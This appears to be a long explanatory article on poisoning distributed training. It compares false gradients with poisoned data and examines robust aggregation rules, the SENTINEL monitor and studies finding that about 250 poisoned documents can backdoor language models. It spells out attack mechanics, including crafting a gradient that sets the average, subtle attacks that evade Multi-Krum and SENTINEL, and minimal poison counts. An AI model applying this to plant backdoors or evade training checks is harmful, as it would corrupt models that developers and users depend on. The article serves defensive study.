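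Bouaziz and colleagues attribute the difference between SGD and Adam to Adam's rescaling of gradients, which keeps the model from diverging so abruptly. That cannot be the whole explanation, because false gradients easily defeated Adam. A likely reason is that Adam limits the size of each step but not its direction. A false gradient can be large enough to determine the direction of the average alone, whereas a few valid images usually cannot outweigh the other 99 per cent of the batch.

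The difference matters for language models, whose developers have mostly used Adam or its variants, but Adam is not a dependable safeguard. The researchers also attacked a very small vision transformer, an image classifier with the same basic architecture as a language model, which they trained with an Adam-type optimiser. Here the results were reversed, and images that imitated the subtle gradient only slowed training, while enough images that imitated the blunt ones made the model useless. The transformer was harder to attack overall and needed more poison, but an operator could not have predicted from the convolutional network's results which attack would succeed.

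### Filters and limits on the images

The researchers repeated the attacks against Multi-Krum, a form of robust aggregation that averages only the gradients closest to their neighbours. They set it to tolerate corruption in up to 10 per cent of contributions. When 5 per cent were corrupted, the blunt false gradients barely affected accuracy, which stayed between 63 and 65 per cent, but the subtle one reduced it to 15 per cent.

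Poisoned images followed the same pattern. When they made up 5 per cent of the batch, Multi-Krum accepted 91 per cent of the images that imitated the subtle gradient and almost none of the others, and accuracy fell drastically. At some other levels of contamination, the attack failed even though Multi-Krum accepted most of the poisoned images. Bouaziz and colleagues conclude that Multi-Krum made training more robust overall but slightly reduced accuracy.

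Tighter limits on the images also weakened the attack. The three rules tested let the attacker use any numbers as pixel values, only values that an ordinary image file can store, or only images very close to a real photograph. The result suggests that checks on incoming data could restrict a poisoner further. Keeping the best version of the model from earlier in training, instead of the last one, limited the damage too.

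Part of the gap between the two attacks might come from poor poisoning methods, which could improve. *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (2025) argues from theory that poor methods don't explain the whole gap, at least under robust aggregation, where arbitrary gradients can harm a model's performance on new examples more than poisoned data can.

### What this means for a corrupt worker

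In the December 2025 journal version, Bouaziz and colleagues describe their set-up as "an impractical threat model for now". They list four assumptions that future work should relax: the attacker has a sample resembling the training data, knows the model's parameters, does not need its images to look legitimate, and can intervene at every step. Someone who plants a page on the web and waits for a crawler could hardly know the parameters or intervene at every step.

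A corrupt worker could easily meet most of these conditions, but it could also send false gradients, which worked far better in every direct comparison under plain averaging. It would have a reason to poison data instead if a check forced it to compute its gradients correctly but did not verify its examples. The results with plain SGD show that such a check would not always prevent serious damage.

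The search for suitable images at each step also took so much computation that the researchers could not test larger models and datasets. A worker in a large run would have to finish its search without noticeably delaying the others. Even without an attack, the convolutional network was far less accurate than the model in the data-ordering experiments on the same images.

These were all availability attacks on image classifiers, and the gap they reveal is probably weak evidence about backdoors. To ruin a model, the attacker has to overpower the honest gradients, which push the model towards better predictions at every step. A backdoor concerns inputs that hardly occur in the honest data, so there is much less to overpower, and the attacker needs only gradients that actual examples produce. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) taught language models of up to 1.4 billion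 parameters a hidden response that appeared nowhere in the training text, using poison that made up less than 0.005 per cent of the tokens. However, an ordinary text-quality filter flagged every poisoned passage.

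## Whether robust aggregation stops either attack

Robust aggregation stops crude false gradients and limits how far either attack can raise a model's average loss, but it does not reliably prevent either attack from planting a backdoor. The operator replaces the plain average of the workers' gradients with a rule that limits the influence of outliers, on the assumption that most workers are honest and that their gradients roughly agree.

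### Why the plain average fails

Under plain averaging, a single worker can make the result any vector it likes, as Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved. To make the average of n gradients equal some target U, the worker sends

n · U − (the sum of the other workers' gradients)

In the running example, the honest gradients are 1.0, 1.2 and 0.8, which add up to 3.0. To make the average −1.0, a corrupt fourth worker must send 4 × (−1.0) − 3.0 = −7, the value used earlier.

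The proof assumes that the corrupt worker knows what the others send. A worker without this knowledge could not produce the target exactly, but it could still send a vector large enough to dominate the result. Giving the workers unequal weights does not help, because the corrupt worker can enlarge its vector to make up for a small weight. Only a weight of zero would stop it, and the operator would have to know which worker is corrupt to assign that weight.

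### The trimmed mean

The trimmed mean treats each parameter separately. For each one, the server sorts the n values it has received, discards the f largest and the f smallest, and averages the rest. The operator chooses f, the number of corrupt workers to tolerate. If z(1) ≤ z(2) ≤ … ≤ z(n) are the sorted values for one parameter, then

trimmed mean = (z(f+1) + … + z(n−f)) / (n − 2f)

With f = 1 and the values 1.0, 1.2, 0.8 and −7, the server discards −7 and 1.2. The average of 0.8 and 1.0 is 0.9, so at a learning rate of 0.1 the parameter moves from 5.0 to 4.91. Without an attack it would have moved to 4.9, and under plain averaging the attacker pushed it up to 5.1.

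If the corrupt worker instead sends 0.7, the server discards 0.7 and 1.2, and the result is again 0.9. An honest worker with a slightly unusual batch could easily have sent 0.7, so the server cannot tell from the four numbers whether that worker is corrupt. Trimming keeps the result within a range that the honest workers determine, here 0.9 to 1.1, whatever the fourth worker sends, but it does not identify attackers.

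The plain average of 1.0, 1.2, 0.8 and 0.7 is 0.925, which is closer to the honest average of 1.0 than the trimmed mean is. When the disturbance is mild, trimming can make the result slightly less accurate than plain averaging, because it also discards an honest value.

A small push in the same direction at every step can add up over a long run, so some attackers build false gradients that look ordinary. A subtle one got past Multi-Krum in the experiments by Bouaziz and colleagues.

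When all workers draw their data from the same source, robust aggregation leaves only a small error. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) showed that the part due to corrupt workers is proportional to the fraction of workers that are corrupt and inversely proportional to the square root of the number of examples per worker. In that analysis, the trimmed mean achieves the best possible order of error. Taking the median of each parameter's values does nearly as well and requires weaker assumptions.

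### Krum

Krum, the rule that Blanchard and colleagues proposed, selects one worker's entire gradient. The server scores each gradient by summing the squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours, then updates the model with the lowest-scoring one. The score excludes more distant gradients because colluding workers could otherwise use a few remote ones to shift the centre of the whole group.

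The guarantee for Krum requires n to be greater than 2f + 2, so tolerating one corrupt worker takes at least five workers. Add an honest fifth worker with a gradient of 1.1 to the example, and each score covers the two nearest neighbours:

| Gradient | Krum score |
|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.02 |
| 1.0 | 0.05 |
| 1.2 | 0.05 |
| 0.8 | 0.13 |
| −7 | 124.84 |

The server picks 1.1. If the corrupt worker sends 0.7 instead of −7, its score is 0.10, lower than the score of 0.13 for the honest 0.8 in the table.

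Blanchard and colleagues proved that the gradient Krum chooses points, on average, less than 90 degrees away from the true gradient if the true gradient is long enough compared with the noise in the honest ones. With one corrupt worker among five, the true gradient must be more than 4.2 times as long as the typical distance between an honest gradient and the true one. With one among 128, the factor is about 16. Gradients tend to shrink as training approaches a minimum while the noise remains, so this condition is likely to fail late in training unless the batches are very large. Krum may still work then, but the proof no longer applies.

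Krum also discards useful information by keeping only one worker's gradient. *Back to the Drawing Board* compares aggregation rules on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 participants whose data differ. Without an attack, Krum reached only 46.9 per cent accuracy, against 86.6 per cent for both the plain average and the trimmed mean. Multi-Krum, which averages several gradients selected by Krum, reached 86.2 per cent.

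Krum also takes a lot of computation, since 128 workers form 8,128 pairs and the server must compare the full gradients of each pair at every step. *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (2025) offers a rule whose running time grows almost linearly, and reports that it neutralises many known poisoning attacks with little loss of accuracy. Even a fast rule needs the separate gradients, which ring all-reduce never collects. Tests also remain small. *Byzantine-Robust Muon* (November 2026) tested a robust rule for the Muon optimiser with 25 workers on images, normally with five corrupt, and nine on language, normally with two corrupt.

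### How much damage poisoned data can still do

Researchers developed robust aggregation rules for Byzantine workers, which can send anything. The conference version of Blanchard and colleagues' work, *Machine Learning with Adversaries* (2017), already listed biased local datasets among the possible causes of Byzantine failures. A defence against Byzantine workers must also cover poisoned data, but it might be needlessly cautious if poisoning is the only threat, and a rule designed only for that might do better.

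In their 2024 paper, Farhadkhani and colleagues proved that it could not do much better for a broad class of training problems. Whether the corrupt workers poison their data or send false gradients, the smallest error that any method can guarantee is of order

(f/n) · (ζ²/μ)

The error is the honest workers' average loss after training, minus the lowest average loss that any model could achieve on their data. As before, f of the n workers are corrupt. ζ² is an upper limit on how much the honest workers disagree, measured as the average squared distance between each one's expected gradient and the mean of those gradients. μ describes how steeply the loss rises away from its minimum. The squared length of the gradient is always at least 2μ times the amount by which the loss exceeds that minimum. "Of order" means the formula is right up to a constant factor.

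The rating model shows why disagreement matters so much. Three honest workers have average ratings of 4.0, 3.8 and 4.2, so the best shared estimate is 4.0, and μ is 1. The table shows where training settles if the fourth worker sends −7 at every step, or if it fills its shard with ratings of 10 and computes honestly.

| Attack by the fourth worker | Plain average | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|
| Sends −7 at every step | 6.33 | 4.1 |
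| Fills its shard with tens | 5.5 | 4.1 |

With trimming, both attacks have the same effect. In each case the server discards the gradients of the fourth worker and the honest worker at 3.8, and training settles at 4.1, the average for the remaining two workers. The excess loss is ½ × 0.1² = 0.005, while the formula gives about 0.007. If the honest averages were 2, 4 and 6, training would settle at 5 instead of 4. The excess loss would be 0.5, and both it and ζ² would be a hundred times as large.

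No rule can avoid this kind of error, because the server cannot tell an honest worker with unusual data from a corrupt one. Suppose three workers have average ratings of 4 and a fourth has an average of 8. The right answer is 4 if the fourth has poisoned its data, but about 5.3 if the fourth is honest and one of the others is corrupt. The server receives identical gradients either way, so any rule must be wrong in at least one case. A corrupt worker can cause this error with false data alone, so the limit applies to both attacks. Farhadkhani and colleagues showed that the trimmed mean comes within a constant factor of this limit even against Byzantine workers, provided that each honest worker sends a running average of its recent gradients.

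When shards are dealt from a single shuffle, the workers' gradients differ very little, so ζ² is close to zero and, by the theorem, corrupt workers cause almost no permanent error. They still slow training down, because the number of steps needed to average out the noise grows in proportion to 1 + f. One corrupt worker roughly doubles that number, constants aside.

Poison that enters before the shuffle is harder to remove. If b of every m examples on every worker are poisoned, the error has an additional term of order (b/m)(σ²/μ), where σ² is the variance of the gradients of individual examples on one worker. This term remains even when ζ² is zero. By this measure, poison from a web crawl that reaches every shard does more lasting damage than the same amount of poison in one worker's shard, and comparing workers cannot expose it because they all have it. To reach the limit in this case, Farhadkhani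 and colleagues also trim the gradients of individual examples inside each worker. Ordinary training software does not keep those gradients separately.

The theorem requires an honest majority and a loss that satisfies the condition on μ throughout. Some non-convex losses satisfy this condition, but nobody has shown that a language model's pre-training loss does. The researchers believe the conclusion holds more widely.

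### Performance on new examples

A model can fit its training data well and still do badly on new examples. *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* analyses this gap, called the generalisation error, through the stability of the training method. A method is stable if replacing one example in an honest worker's data and training again hardly changes the loss on any given example, and such a method has a small generalisation error.

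The paper analyses a rule that averages the n − f gradients that vary least among themselves, where f of the n workers are corrupt. For convex losses, poisoned data adds instability of order f/(n − f) to training, while Byzantine workers can add at least √(f/(n − 2f)) if they make up a third or more of all workers. With five corrupt workers out of 15, those expressions equal 0.5 and 1.0. With seven, they are about 0.9 and 2.6.

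Byzantine workers do more harm here because they can watch the honest gradients and change their behaviour abruptly when one honest example changes, which turns a tiny difference in the data into a large difference in the model. Poisoners commit to a dataset before training starts, and their gradients change only gradually as the model changes.

The size of the gap between the two attacks is unknown when only one worker in a large cluster is corrupt. When fewer than a third of the workers are corrupt, the theory gives only an upper limit on the instability that Byzantine workers cause. For one worker in 128, that limit is about 0.09, compared with 0.008 for poisoned data (again ignoring constants), but the true instability from a Byzantine worker could be much lower. In simulations with 15 workers, false gradients caused a larger generalisation error than the worst poisoned data for every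 number of corrupt workers from one to seven.

### When the plain average does better

Plain averaging sometimes beats the robust rules. Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*, studied workers that change only the labels of their examples and follow their instructions otherwise. Such a worker can do only so much damage. Let A be the greatest distance between a poisoned worker's gradient and the mean honest gradient, and let ξ be the greatest distance between an honest worker's gradient and the same mean. If a share δ of the workers is poisoned, the error that remains after long training is at most of order

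- δ²A² with the plain average
- ρ²ξ² with a robust rule

where ρ depends on the rule and, as long as δ is no more than a third, cannot be lower than δ/(1 − 2δ). With a tenth of the workers poisoned, ρ is at least 0.125. If the poisoned gradients stand out no more than the honest ones do, so that A = ξ, the limit for the plain average is 0.01ξ² and that for a robust rule is at least 0.0156ξ². The gradient of 0.7 in the running example illustrates the same effect, since the plain average was off by 0.075 and the trimmed mean by 0.1.

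Peng and colleagues tested five aggregation rules with ten workers, one of them poisoned. When each worker's images all belonged to one class, every rule lost accuracy, but the plain average was the most accurate. The trimmed mean failed on neural networks. A worker with the only pictures of cats is an outlier, so trimming tends to discard its contribution. When the images were divided evenly at random, the plain average did clearly worse than the robust rules with a simple classifier on MNIST. With neural networks and the same even split, most rules stayed close to the accuracy without an attack.

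These findings are compatible with the other two. Farhadkhani and colleagues consider the worst possible attack and place no limit on how extreme the poisoned data can be, so a rule that is optimal in their sense can still do worse than the plain average against a milder attack. The plain average has no guarantee against a worker that can send anything. The stability results concern performance on new examples after training on a fixed dataset, whereas Farhadkhani and colleagues let honest workers draw fresh examples at every step, which leaves much less room for a gap between performance on training examples and on new ones. A pre-training run that reads most documents once is closer to drawing fresh examples, so the extra harm from Byzantine workers is probably more relevant to fine-tuning, where a model may see a small dataset several times.

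Trimming makes more sense for a developer that distributes shuffled shards than for a federation whose members have very different data. But participants can poison their data most easily in a federation.

### Experience with federated learning

*Back to the Drawing Board* considers the shares of corrupt participants common in research by 2021 unrealistic, because corrupting a quarter of the users of Google's Gboard keyboard would mean corrupting 250 million phones. It considers shares of at most 0.1 per cent realistic for data poisoning and at most 0.01 per cent for false updates, which require breaking into the devices.

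At those levels, plain averaging held up fairly well against attempts to ruin the model. Poisoned data lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 86.6 to 85.1 per cent, and false updates from a tenth as many participants lowered it to 82.9 per cent. On a set of handwritten characters, accuracy fell from 83.4 to 81.4 per cent with poisoned data and to 73.4 per cent with false updates. With robust rules, accuracy fell by less than one percentage point in most settings, even when 1 per cent of participants were corrupt. Limiting the length of each update worked about as well as the more elaborate rules.

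These percentages do not apply to a 25-worker cluster, where one corrupt worker is 4% of the total, 400 times the share assumed for false updates. The paper also discusses federations of up to a hundred organisations, such as banks. It found data poisoning completely ineffective there, and it calls false updates unlikely because the members are bound by contracts and have professionals maintaining their software. That reasoning hardly applies when an operator suspects an intruder or trains on strangers' machines.

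### Monitoring a model split across machines

The rules above compare gradients for the same parameters. If volunteers each hold only some layers of a model, a corrupt machine can also falsify the intermediate results it passes to the next machine or the gradients it passes back. Dolatabadi and colleagues built SENTINEL to catch this. Trusted monitoring machines sit between the layers, keep running averages of what passes through, and flag workers whose output strays too far from those averages. The system bans a worker after several violations or one very severe one.

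In the main experiment, 128 workers trained a 0.6-billion-parameter language model for 5,000 steps. The model had 16 stages with eight workers each. Two workers in each stage were malicious, and only a quarter of the malicious workers were active at a time. The detection score in the table is the F1 score, which is high only if most flagged workers are malicious and most malicious workers are flagged.

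| What the malicious workers falsified | Detection score (%) | Final loss with SENTINEL | Final loss without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 3.82 | 3.82 |
| Intermediate results (12 attacks) | 88–100 | 3.81–3.84 | 3.89–11.76 |
| Gradients passed back (8 attacks) | 86–100 | 3.82–3.97 | 3.94–10.81 |
| Gradients passed back (4 other attacks) | 0 | 3.89–3.99 | 3.89–3.99 |

SENTINEL detected every attack that would have wrecked the model. It missed four kinds of gradient manipulation entirely, though Dolatabadi and colleagues stress that attacks that escape detection do limited harm. The harm is limited compared with a loss of 10, but an increase in loss from 3.82 to 3.99 is not negligible, because the model then gives the correct next token about 16 per cent less probability on average.

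SENTINEL performed worse with a model of about 4 billion parameters. It caught 69 per cent of the malicious workers, and the final loss was 3.71 instead of 3.67. False alarms also increased when more than about 60 per cent of the malicious workers coordinated their attacks.

The system relies on honest machines for the first and last layers and on an initial 1,000 steps without attacks. It does not check the averaging of gradients between copies of the same layers, so an operator would still need a robust rule there. Dolatabadi and colleagues combined the system with such a rule, Krum, and found no significant effect on training. All of their attacks falsified signals to disrupt training, and none used poisoned documents.

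### Why these results say little about backdoors

Nearly all of this evidence concerns average loss or overall accuracy, which a backdoor barely changes. If a trigger occurs in one input in a million and the backdoor raises the loss on those inputs by 10, the average loss rises by 0.00001. Dolatabadi and colleagues' two runs without an attack, one with SENTINEL and one without, differed by 0.002, or 200 times as much. If the honest workers' data never contain the trigger, the average loss on those data need not rise at all.

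A model can therefore satisfy the bound of Farhadkhani and colleagues and still contain a backdoor. Large neural networks have many parameter settings with almost the same loss, and these can respond completely differently to a trigger. In a simple problem with only one best model, low loss would keep the parameters close to the right ones, which would limit what the model could do with any input. Farhadkhani and colleagues considered only untargeted attacks and left targeted ones to future work.

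Robust rules might still stop a backdoor by discarding the gradients that train it into the model. Trimming limits how far one worker can move each parameter in a step, but that limit loosens as honest workers' gradients vary more, and a backdoor may need very little poisoned data.

In federated learning experiments, robust aggregation has not reliably stopped backdoor attacks. *BackFed* (2025), a set of standardised tests for these attacks, found that the trimmed mean and the median do not effectively stop attackers who contribute over many rounds. Krum stopped them when the trigger was fixed, but it failed against attackers who attacked in a single round. Their updates were far from the honest ones but close to one another, and Krum favours gradients with near neighbours. A single corrupt worker has no accomplices sending similar updates, so it should not cause this failure. However, no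 robust rule in the tests reliably stopped attackers who optimised the trigger.

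## How many poisoned documents a backdoor needs

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, planted a simple backdoor in language models of four sizes using 250 poisoned documents per model, even though the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. With 100 documents, the backdoor did not work at any of the four sizes.

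Earlier research usually assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1 per cent. At that threshold, one worker among 1,000 would have to poison its entire shard, and a worker in a larger group could not plant a backdoor at all. The largest model in the study trained on 260 billion tokens, so 0.1 per cent would be 260 million poisoned tokens, whereas the 250 documents contained about 420,000.

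### Seventy-two training runs

The researchers, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained every model from scratch on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that earlier work had found makes the best use of a given amount of computation. They also trained the two smallest models on half and twice as much text. This gave eight combinations of model and dataset, with datasets of 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. For each combination, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the text and repeated every run with three random seeds, for 72 runs in total.

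The backdoor made the model produce gibberish whenever its input contained the trigger. Souly and colleagues chose this behaviour partly because they could measure it at any point during pre-training, whereas many other backdoors can be measured only after a model has learned to follow instructions. They had each model continue 300 test passages with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of the results. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model seems to be choosing between, so gibberish scores very high. The researchers counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, an increase that meant the text had visibly deteriorated.

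The table covers the runs with 250 documents and the standard amount of text. The last column gives approximate values from Anthropic's published charts.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Poisoned share of tokens (%) | Increase in perplexity late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035 | 240 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001 | 410–520 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003 | 400–500 |
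| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016 | 400–500 |

The poisoned share fell more than 20-fold from the top row to the bottom, but the attack did not weaken. The smallest model, which had the highest share of poison, was the least affected. With 500 documents, the differences between models mostly disappeared, and all four had increases between about 355 and 460.

The backdoor also appeared rather suddenly. In Anthropic's charts, the two largest models began to produce gibberish after reading about 100 to 125 poisoned documents, and the smallest after about 150 to 250. The runs with only 100 poisoned documents therefore ended at about the point where the larger models would have started to learn the backdoor. "Near-constant" is a fair description of these results, but 250 is just the middle of the three numbers the researchers tried. The true threshold in their set-up lies somewhere between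 100 and 250.

In most of these comparisons the model and its dataset grew together. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that two effects could therefore have cancelled out, because extra clean text might dilute the poison while a larger model learns more from each example. The runs that varied the text but not the model help to separate these effects. The 600-million-parameter model learned the backdoor after roughly the same number of poisoned documents whether it trained on 6, 12 or 24 billion tokens. This fourfold range is much narrower than the range across the whole study, so the pre-training evidence is stronger for the combined effect of scaling model and dataset together than for the claim that the amount of clean data alone makes no difference.

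### A different behaviour, and denser poison

The researchers taught a second model to switch from English to German after a trigger, to see whether the pattern was peculiar to gibberish. This is a harder test because the model has to keep writing sensible text. Pre-training a large model again for every variation would have been too expensive, so they used Pythia, a family of open models with copies saved at many points during training. They resumed training the 6.9-billion-parameter version from halfway through its original run, for up to 300 steps, on mixtures in which 0.1 to 5 per cent of the examples were poisoned.

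At a given number of poisoned examples, the attack success rate was about the same across this fiftyfold range. Models with a lower poisoning rate had trained on more clean text by the time they reached that number, but the extra clean text made little difference. The amount of original training also had little effect. Four batches made up entirely of poisoned examples produced a high success rate in each of the copies saved after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches.

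The model needed to see more poisoned examples to learn the backdoor when they made up 50 per cent of a batch than when they made up 10 per cent. Souly and colleagues hypothesise that a model must take a certain number of successive gradient steps on poisoned data, which would make extra examples in the same batch less useful, but they did not test this separately. The hypothesis fits the way training works, since all the examples in a batch produce their gradients from the same parameters and the model then takes a single step. The effect appeared only at densities far above what a few hundred documents in a large corpus would produce.

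The backdoor was also hard to notice. Without the trigger, the model kept writing in English, and its accuracy on seven standard tests stayed within one percentage point of the original model's. The model sometimes reacted to strings that resembled the trigger, but this soon became rarer with further training on clean text.

Training on clean data weakened the backdoor slowly. The researchers poisoned the model until the German response was almost certain, then trained it for at least 1,700 more steps on clean data. The success rate started close to 100 per cent in every version, but how fast it fell depended on how they had mixed in the poison. One version's rate fell faster than another's at first but was higher 3,000 steps later. Because they had only three such comparisons, Souly and colleagues draw no conclusion about what makes a backdoor last. In a separate run, which they poisoned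 with five batches near the end of pre-training, the success rate fell roughly logarithmically, so each tenfold increase in clean training lowered it by about the same amount.

### Fine-tuning

Experiments with fine-tuning, the shorter training that turns a pre-trained model into an assistant, most clearly separate the effect of clean data from that of model size. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Using the same model throughout, they varied the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples and ran each setting five times. The number of poisoned examples still determined whether the attack worked, and the hundredfold change in clean data had very little effect.

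The same was true of GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older model that customers could fine-tune through OpenAI's online service. For the switch to German, the success rate passed 80 per cent at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset contained 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. Ninety examples are 9 per cent of the smallest dataset and 0.09 per cent of the largest.

The researchers also fitted formulas to the results. In fine-tuning, the number of poisoned examples needed for a given success rate grew very slowly, roughly as the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset's size. Their formula for the German backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo implies that going from 1,000 to 100,000 examples raises the number required by about five. For the resumed pre-training of Pythia, the best formula did not include the dataset's size. The researchers warn that other formulas would fit the same points nearly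 as well, so these formulas describe the range they tested and are a poor basis for extrapolation.

The number of poisoned examples a backdoor needs also depends on how the model is trained. When the researchers raised the learning rate for GPT-3.5 Turbo sixteenfold, the number fell from 90 to 20, because a model that takes larger steps learns more from each example.

The order of the data mattered too. When all the poisoned examples came at the beginning of fine-tuning, training on 100,000 clean examples afterwards reduced the attack's success rate to almost zero. Poisoned examples at the end worked well if there were enough of them and the learning rate was constant, but badly if the learning rate had fallen by then. The number of poisoned examples predicts the attack's success only when they are scattered through training, as they would be after an ordinary shuffle.

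### Why the count may matter more than the share

Nobody has established why a fixed number of poisoned documents is enough. One plausible explanation is that clean examples contain very little that contradicts a backdoor. The rating model from earlier sections shows how this could work.

Suppose a model has one parameter θ, genuine ratings average 4.0, and an attacker adds ratings of 10. If the false ratings make up a share ε of the data, training brings θ to 4.0 + 6ε. With 250 false ratings among 25,000, the share is 1 per cent and θ ends at 4.06. With the same 250 among 2.5 million, θ ends at 4.0006. Every genuine rating pulls θ back towards 4.0, so in this example the attack's effect depends on the share of false ratings, not their number.

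Now give the model a second parameter φ, which it adds to its estimate only when a rating carries a special mark, and suppose that only the attacker's ratings carry the mark. A genuine rating has no effect on φ, because φ played no part in the estimate and its gradient is zero. A marked rating of 10 moves φ towards 6, the value at which the model predicts 10 for marked items. With plain gradient descent and N·b examples in each batch, each marked rating closes a fraction η/(N·b) of the remaining gap, where η is the learning rate. After k of them, the gap is

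6 · (1 − η/(N·b))^k

If each marked rating closes 1 per cent of the gap, φ reaches about 3.8 after 100 of them and 5.5 after 250. The formula does not include the number of genuine ratings in between.

A real backdoor cannot be as separate as φ. A language model uses the same parameters for many purposes, and AdamW shrinks all of them slightly at every step. Clean training also wore the backdoor down in the experiments, so clean data has some effect on it. The explanation only requires that clean data erase the backdoor more slowly than scattered poison builds it up. The slow decline that Souly and colleagues measured is consistent with that, but they did not test the explanation directly.

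The formula also includes the batch size, so a document has less weight in a batch of four million tokens than in a batch of one million. Adam probably cancels some of this dilution, though this too is conjecture. It divides each parameter's step by the typical size of that parameter's recent gradients, which would be small for a parameter that clean examples rarely affect.

Theory has offered limited help. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025), which studies backdoors from a single poisoned example, notes that some earlier bounds on an attack's success loosen in proportion to the dataset's size when the number of poisoned examples is small and constant. Such bounds could not be used to predict the new finding or rule it out.

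*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (2026) proposes feature learning as an explanation for the near-constant number of poisoned documents a backdoor needs. In feature learning, a network builds new internal detectors during training instead of only reweighting those it already has. The paper analyses a single artificial neuron that can build a detector for the trigger. If the poisoned share falls to a sixteenth, the trigger must be twice as strong for the attack to work equally well, compared with four times as strong without feature learning. This explains why the share matters less than expected, but the required trigger strength still depends on it, and a result for one neuron may not hold for a language model.

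### Damage to overall quality depends on the share

An attacker who wants to make the whole model worse faces the situation of the parameter θ, where every clean example pulls the other way. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, measured this kind of damage. They trained five models of between 135 million and 1.29 billion parameters on text with various shares of poison. They then compared each one with a clean model that had the same design, amount of training and learning-rate schedule. Their measure was the relative increase in perplexity on clean text,

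Δ = (perplexity of the poisoned model / perplexity of the clean model) − 1

and they found that it roughly followed a power law,

Δ ≈ C · ε^a

where ε is the poisoned share of the tokens, and C and a are constants fitted to the results. If a is 1, a tenth of the poison does a tenth of the damage. The number of poisoned documents enters only through the share, so an attacker who faces ten times as much clean data needs about ten times as much poison for the same effect.

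The simplest theory predicts that a should be 2. The best parameters for clean data minimise the clean loss, and near a smooth minimum the loss rises with the square of the distance from it. A small share of poison ε moves the parameters by a distance proportional to ε, so the excess loss is proportional to ε². In the rating model, the parameter moves by 6ε, so the excess loss on genuine ratings is ½ · (6ε)² = 18ε². Doubling the share from 1 to 2 per cent quadruples the excess from 0.0018 to 0.0072.

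The language models did not follow this prediction. Their exponents were not whole numbers, drifted during training and varied with model size. The exponent started near 1, then fell in the smaller models and rose in the larger ones. Halder and colleagues prove that such exponents cannot arise if the loss is smooth and training reaches a well-defined minimum. They suggest that the exponents come from rare kinds of text that a model has only partly learned when training stops. They derive this exactly for a much simpler model and call its application to language models a hypothesis. They also warn that the power law may not continue to very small shares. The shares they tested were larger than those in research on backdoors.

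The two studies' findings are compatible. Both used documents that paired a trigger with gibberish or a change of language, but Halder and colleagues did not measure whether the trigger worked, and the power law describes only text without the trigger. A few hundred documents in a large corpus can therefore be far too few to affect a model's general quality and still be enough to determine what it does after a trigger.

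### Other behaviours need other numbers

Souly and colleagues tested a narrow set of behaviours and pre-trained no model above 13 billion parameters. They did not establish whether more complex behaviours need more data, or whether backdoors from pre-training survive realistic post-training. Anthropic adds that it is unclear how far the trend continues in larger models, and that earlier work found some backdoors, such as those affecting code, harder to plant than those that produce gibberish.

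Later experiments confirm that the number depends on the behaviour. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model with 4 billion parameters to carry out a hidden extra action when a trigger was present. They varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples independently across 161 runs. No backdoor worked with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even where 750 made up nearly half of the data, and success became common only from about 1,000. Success showed no steady trend with the share of poisoned examples. The count again predicted success, but the number needed was much higher than for switching to German. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested another behaviour and found that 250 poisoned documents had no effect after clean post-training at any of three model sizes.

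Near the threshold, an attack's success depended heavily on chance. In four runs by Pallakonda and colleagues that used the same data but different random seeds, attack success rates ranged from 23 to 99.7 per cent, although the final training losses were almost the same.

The share of poisoned examples did affect how well the backdoor stayed hidden. When poisoned examples did not outnumber clean ones, 31 of the 36 models with a working backdoor showed the behaviour on at most 2 per cent of ordinary requests, compared with 7 of 27 when poisoned examples were the majority. Clean examples seem to teach the model when to behave normally, and a pre-training corpus contains many of them.

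### 250 documents in one shard

None of these experiments put all the poison in the hands of one worker, but the published figures show what that would look like. The poisoned documents of Souly and colleagues averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them come to 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016 per cent of the 260 billion on which the largest model trained. If 1,000 workers had shared that run equally, each shard would have contained 260 million tokens. With all 250 documents in one shard, the poisoned share of that shard would be

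420,000 / 260,000,000 ≈ 0.16 per cent

and the other 999 shards would be clean. With 128 workers, the number in the Llama 3 run, it would be about 0.02 per cent.

Placing these documents with one worker in a thousand does not in itself dilute them, because plain averaging weights all examples equally. This is an inference from the arithmetic, and no experiment has confirmed it. The timing would also be much the same. Souly and colleagues scattered their documents at random through the whole dataset, so each one could appear at any step of the run. A document placed at random in one shard could also appear at any step, because each worker reads through its shard over the whole run. In both cases the model trains on an occasional poisoned example among many clean ones, and the averaged gradient does not show which machine supplied the poisoned example.

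The inference depends on the operator taking a plain average of the workers' gradients. If the operator clips each worker's gradient separately, or uses a robust rule that discards outliers, it matters which worker holds the poison. The inference also assumes that the total batch stays the same size however many workers share it. If each added worker brings more examples to every step, each document counts for less because the batch is larger, but this applies equally to poison scattered across all the shards.

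A worker that supplies a thousandth of the training data can poison at most 0.1 per cent of it. If harm to general quality rises with the poisoned share, as Halder and colleagues found, then adding workers reduces the harm that any one of them can do to general quality by poisoning its data. Adding workers gives no comparable protection against a backdoor that needs only a fixed number of documents.

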